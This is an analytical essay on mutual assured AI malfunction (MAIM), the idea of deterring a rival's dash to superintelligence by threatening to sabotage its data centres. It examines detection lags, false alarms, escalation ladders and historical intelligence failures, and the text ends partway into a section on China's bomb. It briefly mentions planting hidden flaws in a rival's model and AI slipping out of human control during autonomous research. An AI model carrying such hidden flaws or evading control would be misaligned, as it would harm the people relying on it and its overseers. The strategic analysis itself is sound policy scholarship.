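# How deterrence by threat of sabotage depends on seeing a rival's AI progress

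## Why a threat of sabotage needs sight of the rival

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. No such system exists, but the leading AI companies are working towards it. Strategists considering how governments would respond if a rival came close worry most about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist its holder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this a "strategic monopoly". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence itself. On this view, a rival's project threatens other states' survival before anyone has used it as a weapon, and a promise of peaceful use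 would not remove the threat. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, American assurances would not comfort Russia.

A state that reasons this way has a motive to stop the rival's project before it finishes, and may well have the means. AI developers depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run their systems, and much of it sits in large, fixed and fragile sites. An attacker could corrupt a training run, cut the electricity or, at the extreme, bomb the building. Several strategists therefore propose a standing threat that any state or company making a dash, an attempt to reach superintelligence before its rivals can react, will suffer sabotage. The best-known version is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Such a threat can work only if the state making it can tell when a dash has begun.

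### Deterrence, red lines and striking first

Deterring someone means attaching a penalty to an action so that it looks less attractive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, sets out the parts of a deterrent threat in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The deterring state draws a red line, an act that it states or implies will bring a response. Its rival must believe that the state is able and willing to respond, and the penalty must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

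MIRI uses Taiwan as an example. The United States wants to prevent a Chinese invasion, the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic measures. Three of MIRI's conditions for success concern the red line: the rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, and the deterring state must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. In the Taiwan case, the line is easy to monitor and hard to avoid crossing, since nobody can seize a defended island of that size without a visible assault. A red line for an AI project is harder to monitor and easier to evade.

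Deterrence by denial threatens to make an act fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm even if the act succeeds, such as sanctions after an invasion. Sabotage of an AI project is mainly denial, because what the rival loses is the project itself. Analysts often regard denial as steadier and less likely to cause escalation, MIRI notes, but it may not deter a rival unless it makes failure almost certain. Timing also matters much more for denial, because sabotage must happen before the project succeeds, while punishment can still hurt the rival afterward.

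Sabotaging a project before it is complete is a kind of first strike. *Striking First* (2006), a study from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, distinguishes preemptive attacks from preventive ones. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall a blow that the attacker thinks is imminent. The study's model case is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. Writers on AI use these terms loosely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By RAND's definitions, most sabotage of an unfinished AI project would be preventive.

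The distinction between preemption and prevention matters legally because international law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence and usually rejects prevention. A government considering preemption must judge whether an attack is coming and how soon, while one considering prevention must predict what its rival will later be able to do and want to do. The RAND team warned that easily visible objects and actions reveal intentions only to a limited degree, so both kinds of attack rely heavily on closely guarded information from agents or intercepted signals. The team judged that better intelligence collection can reduce this difficulty but not remove it.

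### Retaliation can wait, sabotage cannot

A government that relies on nuclear retaliation needs weapons that can survive an enemy's strike. Early warning is valuable, but with such weapons the government can still carry out its threat if the warning fails, because it will know about the strike once it happens.

Sabotage has to come before the event that the saboteur fears, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja draw this contrast in reply to critics who fault the scheme for lacking the sure retaliation and clear attribution on which nuclear deterrence rests. They argue that the risk of sabotage can influence a rival's decision even if the rival does not know who would carry it out. That is a fair answer on attribution, but the threat still depends entirely on foresight. If a rival has already gained a decisive strategic advantage, then by definition nobody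 can effectively punish it. The deterring state must therefore act on intelligence about an unfinished project inside buildings that its rival controls, and on a forecast of what that project will become.

### The timing condition

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also published by MIRI, put the requirement in terms of "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Other countries must be able to detect the advance and respond to it faster than that. With the response split into its parts, the condition reads:

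**detection lag + response time < window**

A kitchen fire illustrates the terms. A pan catches fire while the household is asleep. The window is the time from the first flame until the fire is too big for an extinguisher. The detection lag is the time from the first flame until the smoke alarm sounds. The response time is how long the household takes to wake up, realize there is a fire, find the extinguisher and use it. Suppose the window is ten minutes. If the alarm sounds after three minutes and the response takes four, the household puts the fire out with three minutes to spare. If the only alarm is two floors up and sounds after seven minutes, the same four-minute response ends a minute too late.

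For a dash, the window runs from its start until sabotage can no longer prevent a decisive lead. That may happen well before the project is finished, because a trained AI model is a set of files, and a copy held elsewhere survives the destruction of the data centre that produced it. MIRI similarly notes that developers can restart a training run from the last good version after an attack. The detection lag runs from the start of the dash until the rival discovers it. Response time is how long it then takes for analysts to assess the report, leaders to decide, and somebody to carry out an operation, which may need months of preparation if none was done beforehand.

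MIRI doubts that a dash must have a clear beginning, because AI models speed up human researchers' work gradually, and a developer could approach full automation without taking any single step that obviously justifies an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. If the start is vague, the detection lag and the window are vague too. Neither state will know the formula's three quantities precisely, and deterrence depends on the rival's own estimate of them. A rival that believes it can finish unnoticed may dash even though the other side would in fact catch it, and the result is then sabotage, with whatever follows, instead of restraint.

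Still, the inequality helps identify how a state can make up a shortfall. The state can watch its rival more closely, prepare its response in advance, or seek arrangements that lengthen the window. Barnett and Scher consider agreed monitoring and the dismantling of data centres for this purpose. But a hurried government can most easily shorten its response time by cutting the assessment, in which analysts check whether an alarming report is true.

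### The discrimination condition

A threat of sabotage works only if the rival expects to be sabotaged if it dashes and left alone if it does not, so speed alone is not enough. A rival that expects sabotage either way loses nothing by going ahead.

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that scholars of coercion have concentrated on making threats credible and severe and have neglected whether the target can avoid the pain by complying. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that "stop or I'll shoot" implies a promise not to shoot the person who stops. Library fines likewise bring books back because readers who return them on time pay nothing. Strength does not guarantee success either, since American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time on the three counts that Pauly cites.

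His case studies concern attempts to make states give up nuclear programmes, which is harder than deterring a step not yet taken. He grants that deterrent threats are by nature somewhat more reassuring, but holds that every coercive threat contains an assurance of this kind. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* also argues that power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A government with an excellent ability to wreck data centres would easily convince its rival that it could strike, but might find it very hard to convince that rival that it would hold back.

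A government that wants to spare harmless projects must be able to recognise them. It can mistake a harmless project for a dash (a false alarm) or fail to notice a real one (a missed dash). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives an example of each. In the first, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In the second, American agencies fail to learn that a Chinese developer has adopted a powerful new model architecture, so there is no response.

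Both errors weaken deterrence, because missed dashes make a dash look safer and false alarms make restraint look pointless. A state cannot avoid both by changing how much evidence it requires before it acts. If it strikes on thin evidence, it will catch more dashes but also wreck more harmless projects, and requiring strong evidence does the reverse. Waiting for more information may improve its judgement but leaves it less time to act. Only better sight of the rival reduces both errors without slowing the response.

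Arnold expects a fearful state to attack on doubtful evidence, because it would see missing a rival's dash for advanced AI as fatal and a mistaken attack as merely dangerous. The rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise the danger and want states to develop ways of telling destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Arnold doubts that either Washington or Beijing could draw that distinction both accurately and quickly. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but he is right to look for both, since a correct answer that comes too late to act on is no more useful than a wrong one.

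### The software-only loop

AI improves partly because developers buy more compute and partly because researchers find better algorithms and training methods, which get more out of existing compute. People now do much of that research with AI assistance. In a software-only loop, AI systems would do it themselves while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. They would propose changes, write the code, run the experiments and build an improved system, which would then take over as the researcher. The loop becomes a software-only intelligence explosion if progress keeps speeding up from one round to the next, but it slows down if each round yields less than the last. The nearest term in the MAIM literature is "intelligence recursion", by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean fully autonomous AI research and development. That term is broader, because a recursion could also draw on new chips and data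 centres. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI-led research might do a decade's work in a year, or in a month.

A software-only loop is the hard case for a threat of sabotage because it needs no new building, chip order or power line that outsiders could see or count from a distance. It would run on machines that the rival had already installed, perhaps for ordinary customers. That strains both conditions. Detection takes longer without outward signs, and Barnett and Scher warn that breakout times may be very short, even on limited compute, once AI systems can automate AI research. The same data centre could run a chatbot one week and automated researchers the next, so outsiders could not tell the harmless use from the dash by looking at the building. MIRI finds the step from acceptable use, such as autonomous software development, to a decisive advantage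 so short that the monitoring required seems "practically unattainable". A loop would still leave traces in the company's code, internal messages and staff's work, and Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to reach them. The deterring state would then depend on spies and intrusions, whereas satellite photographs can help to reveal a new data centre.

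## Mutual assured AI malfunction, the main proposal

Most of the debate about sabotaging a rival's AI goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They wanted governments to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, to stay competitive, and to deter one another from bids for dominance. They called the deterrent part mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critical essay for RAND, regards MAIM as the linchpin of the strategy.

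The idea of bombing data centres predates MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that its signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to MIRI, his proposal assumes that outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than humans. MAIM makes the same assumption but does not depend on a treaty. Yudkowsky's airstrike would have enforced an agreement between states, which can also provide for inspections. Under MAIM, each state acts on its own and at first has only the information it can gather itself.

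### Why sabotage might be the default

Suppose one state is close to building a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it gains an advantage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including its makers. Both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so those states can conclude that the project must be stopped before it finishes without working out which outcome is more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the developer's allies would have reason to worry, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

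This reasoning depends on a large gap between the leader and everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that such a gap will open. When they wrote, they put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But if AI systems made research ten times faster, six months would be a long lead, because the leader would make as much progress in that time as used to take five years.

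States would also have the means to act. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against this, but doing so would take time and money that its competitors were spending on research.

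A government planning a bid for dominance through AI therefore has to assume that rivals will disable its project before it nears completion. The hoped-for result is a stand-off like the one between nuclear powers, in which no government tries for a monopoly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer MAIM both as a forecast and as advice. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed version of the paper in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become the default regime as nations recognise the possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that its most basic form needs no treaty, because spying on a rival's AI and preparing attacks on its data centres are already ordinary duties of intelligence agencies and cyber commands. They advise making this default less dangerous by discussing red lines, settling which responses are proportionate, and adding verification later.

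There are reasons to doubt the forecast. MIRI asks why, export controls aside, states are not already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects. Mazarr, writing later, finds that neither side seems to think in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to shift once security officials understand the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the default then depends on governments changing their minds, which they have not yet done. Governments can spy on AI laboratories without this change, but a threat of sabotage will alter a rival's plans only if both governments believe in it.

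### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks" and arrange them as an escalation ladder, from quiet and limited steps to open and violent ones. A ladder gives the target a chance to back down between steps. It also lets an attacker who is unsure whether milder methods will work try them first. How much the attacker needs to know differs greatly from rung to rung.

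| Rung | What the attacker does | What the attacker must know to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | Which organisations and people to watch |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils a training run or damages equipment | How the project works inside and what stage it has reached |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts the project's computers or the services they rely on | Which systems matter and how to reach them |
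| Strikes on data centres | Destroys buildings and equipment | Where the buildings are |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks or threatens things unrelated to AI | Almost nothing about the project itself |

Covert sabotage requires the most detailed knowledge of a rival's AI project, while a missile strike requires little more than coordinates. A state with a poor view of its rival therefore loses its milder options first and is left with the violent ones. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to adopt the strongest cyber defences, because weaker defences let foreign governments see more and make them less likely to resort to physical strikes.

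An attacker can strike a data centre if it knows the address, but to justify the strike it must also decide that the work inside is a dash and not a commercial service. That decision requires the same inside knowledge as covert sabotage. Striking one site may also not be enough. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a ruined data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

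MIRI doubts that any action short of general war would do more than delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference before the run is complete. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have. AI hardware may be spread over many sites with different equipment and operators, and an operator who spots an attack can switch off the power. In the strategy games *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay, had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwar or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He grants that the sample is small. The outcomes of such games also depend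 heavily on what the designers assume about how well sabotage works, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

Delaney gives reasons to rate sabotage more highly. The hardware is still concentrated in a few places, and protecting it would take long enough that the country that is behind might catch up. An attacker could also plant hidden flaws in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so. A government that could no longer trust its own AI with military work would lose much of the advantage it was racing for, even if its data centres were undamaged.

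### Intelligence recursion as the red line

The clearest red line in the paper is an intelligence recursion, the step to fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and sets them to work on better AI. Multiplying the two numbers gives the output of a million human researchers, but the real gain would be far smaller because the copies would share a limited supply of computers for their experiments and would often wait for results. The paper's argument still holds with a much smaller gain, since even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

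The recursion is a natural place for a red line because both of the original fears are strongest there. A small lead can quickly become decisive, and humans have little oversight while AI systems design their own successors. A line there can still permit ordinary commercial AI. In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks described the line as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and said that it would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". He expected a recursion to take months, and the timing of the scheme depends on that estimate.

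To detect a recursion, outsiders have to see several different things. The easiest is the hardware, since a frontier data centre is large and gives off a lot of heat. The scheme relies on espionage to learn how far AI systems have replaced the human researchers inside and how fast results are arriving. States would also need to judge what a new model can do. An appendix to the paper names three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Finally, states would watch how a rival responds to pressure, such as whether it lets inspectors in or starts to fortify its data centres.

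A rival can see only the hardware and the fortifications from a distance. Whether a company has crossed the red line depends on internal facts, namely how much of the research its AI does and what an unreleased model can do.

### Seven conditions and a circle

MIRI's essay tests MAIM against a checklist for successful deterrence, built partly on Mazarr's earlier work:

1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
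2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The penalty outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

MAIM does worst on the conditions about the red line. Salami slicing makes it hard to say when a developer has automated its research, and Abecassis shows that moving the line earlier does not solve this. A ban on models that are merely *capable* of automated research would also cover ordinary commercial products, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to spare. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model trained to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too.

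Monitoring is harder still, because even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding flaws in software. After the main training run, they can extend a model's abilities with further training and with software that lets it act on its own, so a test during development may miss what the finished system can do. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge those abilities from a distance, using intercepted opinions and stolen documents.

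Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with poor visibility into a rival's AI progress can use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency, such as inspections, so that it need not rely on spies alone. Abecassis replies that this argument is circular. To get inspections, the state must threaten to respond if its rival crosses the red line. The rival will take this threat seriously only if it believes the state would notice the crossing, but the state needs the inspections to notice it.

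Abecassis sees one way around this problem. A state could threaten to attack its rival's harmless AI projects, or assets unrelated to AI, unless the rival allows inspections. The state would not need to see the suspect project to make this threat. Abecassis thinks the approach would be unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that anything a rival revealed under such pressure would need very careful checking.

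The circularity is a real difficulty, but it is less strict than he suggests, because visibility comes in degrees. Spies may see enough to make a threat of sabotage somewhat credible. That threat may secure some access, which would make the next threat more credible. Hendrycks and Khoja describe this kind of growth when they say that deterrence can begin with what nations can do alone and mature into international verification. A state could also punish a rival for refusing inspection, since a refusal is plainly visible. But a rival may refuse because the building holds military or commercial secrets, even though no dash is under way. Punishing it would then be a false alarm, the kind that makes restraint look pointless. And if spies see almost nothing at the start, the first threat won't be credible and the process can't begin.

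On credibility, MIRI notes that covert methods would probably only slow a project, and that it is unclear whether any leader would risk the war that an open attack might start. Escalating gradually could make the threat of open attack more credible by showing determination. The last condition is harder to judge. Leaders who dislike risk might give up a dash that had a good chance of failing, even if the prize was enormous, but fear of a rival's dash could push the same leaders to gamble. Governments may also let private companies continue because they fear that any interference would make them lose the race.

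### What a state loses by stopping

Within the month, RAND published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary in which three of its researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), question whether even a believable threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state that halts its AI programme loses essentially what it would lose in a maiming attack, namely the programme, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the core of this objection in order to answer it.

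Some simple algebra shows what this objection depends on. Count the position of a state with no advanced AI programme as zero. Let V be the value of a successful dash, and K the value of the AI work that the state may keep if it respects the red line. Let C be any punishment beyond the loss of the programme. Finally, let q be the chance that rivals detect the dash and disable it in time. A government that compares average outcomes will hold back if

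**K > (1 − q)V − qC**

In the case the RAND researchers describe, K and C are both zero. The right-hand side is then positive for every q below 1, so the state dashes unless it is certain to be stopped. Now suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 100 and the state can keep work worth 20 by complying. With no extra punishment, it holds back if q is above 80 per cent. Adding a punishment of 50 lowers the threshold to about 53 per cent. If sabotage works nine times in ten once a state has noticed a dash, its rival will hold back only if it expects that state to notice more than about 89 per cent of dashes without the punishment, or 59 per cent with it. Both the punishment and the work kept by complying therefore reduce how much visibility the threat needs.

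Hendrycks and Khoja in effect answer the RAND objection by raising K. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, and so encourage the rival to pursue safer ones. A government that complied would keep its chatbots, its military software and its human-led research, so it would lose much less by stopping than by being sabotaged. This is a good reply to the objection as it stands, but a narrow prohibition requires observers to tell forbidden research from permitted research in the same building. A broad prohibition, such as one on all large data centres, would be easier to monitor but would leave the complying state with little worth keeping.

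The other substitute is punishment. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on it, because delay alone will not deter a government that sees the outcome as either world dominance or subjugation. MAIM would then shift from deterrence by denial to threatening a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja also lower the standard that the scheme has to meet. They argue that even if a rival kept racing, it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. They call the scheme useful for that reason, though they do not believe that a state expecting so firm a response would in practice race at all costs. The lower standard is easier to defend, but a scheme that met only this standard would not keep the peace as deterrence is meant to. It would slow the race while both sides kept running it and sabotage continued.

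### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and check whether MAIM has them. They find four missing: a clear red line, a clear view of what the rival is doing, a sure way to tell who is behind an attack, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are doubtful that MAIM has the other three, since the means of retaliation might not survive, an attack might not succeed, and states might not keep control of the weapon itself.

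The essay identifies two problems with visibility. A developer might hide a project by spreading it over many sites or building underground. Even if the project is in plain view, a rival may be unable to tell how dangerous the AI is, whereas the danger of an incoming missile is clear. The essay's point about attribution is weaker. As a defender of the MAIM paper notes in a comment beneath the essay, it concerns attacks carried out *by* AI systems, while MAIM concerns attacks *on* AI projects.

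Wildeford and Delaney's most damaging objection is that a rival can deter the sabotage. The American government said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American data centres would have to weigh that risk, and might prefer to accept the chance of American dominance. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, fortify its AI projects, and deliberately make their progress hard to assess. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm understandings between the two sides. The strategy also means that a watched state partly controls how visible its progress is, and a government bent on winning has every reason to make it less visible.

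Mazarr goes further and says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, so neither had to hurry, whereas MAIM makes striking first the rule. A state that expects to build superintelligence before anyone can attack may also expect the superintelligence to prevent the attack. He repeats a warning from the RAND commentary that each government would study the other's AI work with near paranoia, and that the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". No precedent exists to test this forecast, but it agrees with Arnold's expectation that a fearful state would attack on doubtful evidence.

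The commenter who defended the paper concedes part of this, agreeing that MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence because states have a limited view of their rivals and can't be sure attacks would work. The commenter thought neither problem was pressing while security was terrible and there were few frontier data centres, but that states would eventually have to deal with both.

### Whether a red line can be vague

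In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja reject the idea that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws against "unreasonable" conduct also restrain people, although nobody can say exactly where reasonable conduct ends. Hendrycks and Khoja think a threshold as vague as "AGI", meaning AI that matches human ability in general, would be useless, but that governments could start from a rough line and clarify it through continuing talks. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has defined exactly what a jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet the possibility of a shootdown makes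 Russia more careful.

A line therefore doesn't have to be precise to deter a government, and a vague one may even make it keep a greater distance. But in all these examples the forbidden act is easy to notice. People notice a blackout within seconds, a jet shows up on radar, and a court hears evidence about what the defendant did. Those who commit the act may be unsure how others will judge it, but they expect others to learn of it. A developer who thinks nobody will find out about a recursion has no reason to care where the line is, however precise it is.

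If talks fail to make the line clear, Hendrycks and Khoja say, early escalation can do so, because a mild attack shows the rival that it has gone too far. This is plausible for the middle of the escalation ladder, where an open cyberattack on a data centre, followed by a diplomatic protest, would be hard to misunderstand. But a state can send such a message only after it has noticed the activity it objects to. Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send it, because if the sabotage works as intended, the developer blames a software fault for a training run that went badly.

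For the same reason, this part of their reply is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor attribution. A developer may well fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it, but an attack meant as a message has to be recognisable as an attack, and it helps if the target knows who objects and what would satisfy them. On the early rungs, a state cannot easily hide its role while also making its wishes clear.

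Hendrycks and Khoja also treat a rival's behaviour under pressure as evidence of its intentions. If it fortifies its data centres, refuses to negotiate and carries on despite milder attacks, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Such conduct is easier to observe than the research itself, and revealing it may be the best use of the ladder for a state with poor intelligence on its rival's progress. But it is weak evidence, since a government may fortify its data centres simply because foreigners have begun to sabotage them. Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure for purely defensive reasons, and a country that took his advice would look belligerent by this test.

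Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics who say that states cannot see well enough, including Arnold in his essay for AI Frontiers, that the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and not from MAIM. Governments would fear one another's projects and be tempted to attack them even if nobody had proposed a doctrine. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly drive states to escalate too early or by mistake. The reply is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would remove it. Their case that it would depends on better transparency. They expect deterrence to give states a reason to accept measures such as checks on where chips are and inspections of data centres. Until states adopt such measures, MAIM relies on espionage, and on Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a recursion would take long enough for spies to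 find it.

### Putting numbers on the forecast

Delaney later broke the forecast into three claims and gave his own probability for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China carries out the sabotage. He thinks the roles could be reversed, and that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete, might have a stronger motive than China.

Delaney's first estimate is a probability of about 70 per cent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party would fall from power or China would cease to be a great power. The estimate depends on both whether China sees what is happening and what it would conclude. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American laboratories closely, and expects progress to be slow enough for it to notice. But many influential people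 in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and an unexpected breakthrough could surprise the country. Even with an accurate picture of American research, Chinese leaders would not know what its results will make possible.

Delaney thinks that if China does expect disempowerment, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it responds with sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months. The strategic case for sabotage seems strong to him, but he thinks leaders may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. War over Taiwan would make it easier, because an attack on American soil would no longer seem outlandish.

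The last estimate is also about 60 per cent. It is the probability that, if the first two claims hold, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks that most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that a settlement would be easier to accept if China limited its own AI as well. But hawks in Washington might portray any settlement as weakness, or the government might mistake China's warnings for a bluff.

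Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. This is Delaney's probability that MAIM describes what will happen, in the sense that it slows AI development by at least six months and possibly by much longer. Though he does not spell it out, his numbers also imply a 42 per cent chance that China fears disempowerment and sabotages American AI effectively, and about a 17 per cent chance that this happens and the United States does not back down.

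All three inputs are one researcher's judgement. Lowering each by ten points would cut the result from 25 per cent to 15 per cent, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39 per cent. The first input covers both detection and China's beliefs about what superintelligence would do, so a reader who thinks that a dash could stay hidden would need to lower that input, and therefore the result. The 25 per cent also excludes the chance that the arrangement lasts. Delaney treats that separately, and thinks that it depends crucially on verification, because a government that cannot confirm its rival's restraint is under pressure to break out first.

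## What intelligence services saw of earlier secret weapons programmes

Delaney's forecast assumes that Chinese intelligence would follow American laboratories closely enough to notice how near they were to superintelligence. Governments have tried to follow one another's secret weapons programmes since the 1940s, and declassified files let historians compare what officials believed with the facts. Often an intelligence service knew that a programme existed, and even where its main buildings were, but misjudged how far it had got. That mistake is serious for a would-be saboteur, who has to act before the programme succeeds.

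Most of the well-documented cases are nuclear. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which states make in enrichment plants and reactors that are large and have few other uses. States make biological weapons with fermenters and laboratories much like those used for vaccines. This difference affected what outsiders could see from a distance and what they could learn only from an insider.

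### Stalin's bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast back to October 1946, when the office responsible expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Later revisions narrowed the forecast towards the end of that range, which made it less accurate. A CIA paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, repeated the mid-1953 date (Burr, 2009).

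The analysts never doubted that the Soviet Union had an atomic programme. They had hoped to follow it through scientific papers, but Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on atomic energy during the war, and the sites were deep inside the country and run by the security police. So the analysts estimated the programme's progress from the supply of uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. The analysts used this estimate of Soviet ore to work out how large a programme the country could supply. They did not know that by 1946 Soviet miners were digging usable ore in the Urals.

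Western analysts misjudged the Soviet atomic programme because they trusted their estimate of its uranium ore over better evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant had begun to make exceptionally pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed wagons of it leaving for a uranium works near Moscow. With that much calcium, the Soviets could have been producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to a large programme, but it required more ore than they thought the Soviets had, so they concluded that the programme was going badly.

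Steury offers several explanations for the CIA's misjudgement of the Soviet bomb programme, including that analysts trained as scientists distrusted reports from agents and that their office was focused on other problems. The office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. A month after the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence blamed the reliance on pre-war geology. The agency had collected the evidence it needed but failed to put it together.

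The Americans detected the explosion itself much more quickly. On 3 September, five days after the test, an air force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection network had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes. President Truman received a first, cautious report on 9 September, as Burr (2019) recounts, and announced the test on 23 September, after several laboratories had examined the samples. Even this detection would have come too late for a saboteur, because the weapon was already finished.

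Burr adds that Truman's announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know that the Americans had a system for detecting tests. Such a system may help the state that has it even if it is secret, but it cannot deter a rival who does not know about it.

Before the test, Washington had tried to slow the Soviet programme by controlling ore and restricting exports. The shortage of rich ore did hold the Soviets back, but the analysts took the restrictions as proof that the problem was contained. After the test, American planners called for a huge rise in military spending, but the United States had time to adjust to the surprise.

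### China and the strike that did not happen

Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale effort to build a nuclear bomb in January 1955. Nearly six years later, in December 1960, an American intelligence estimate convinced officials that the programme was real and gave 1963 as the most likely year for a first test. China tested on 16 October 1964, so the United States had almost four years' notice. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct how two presidents responded in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

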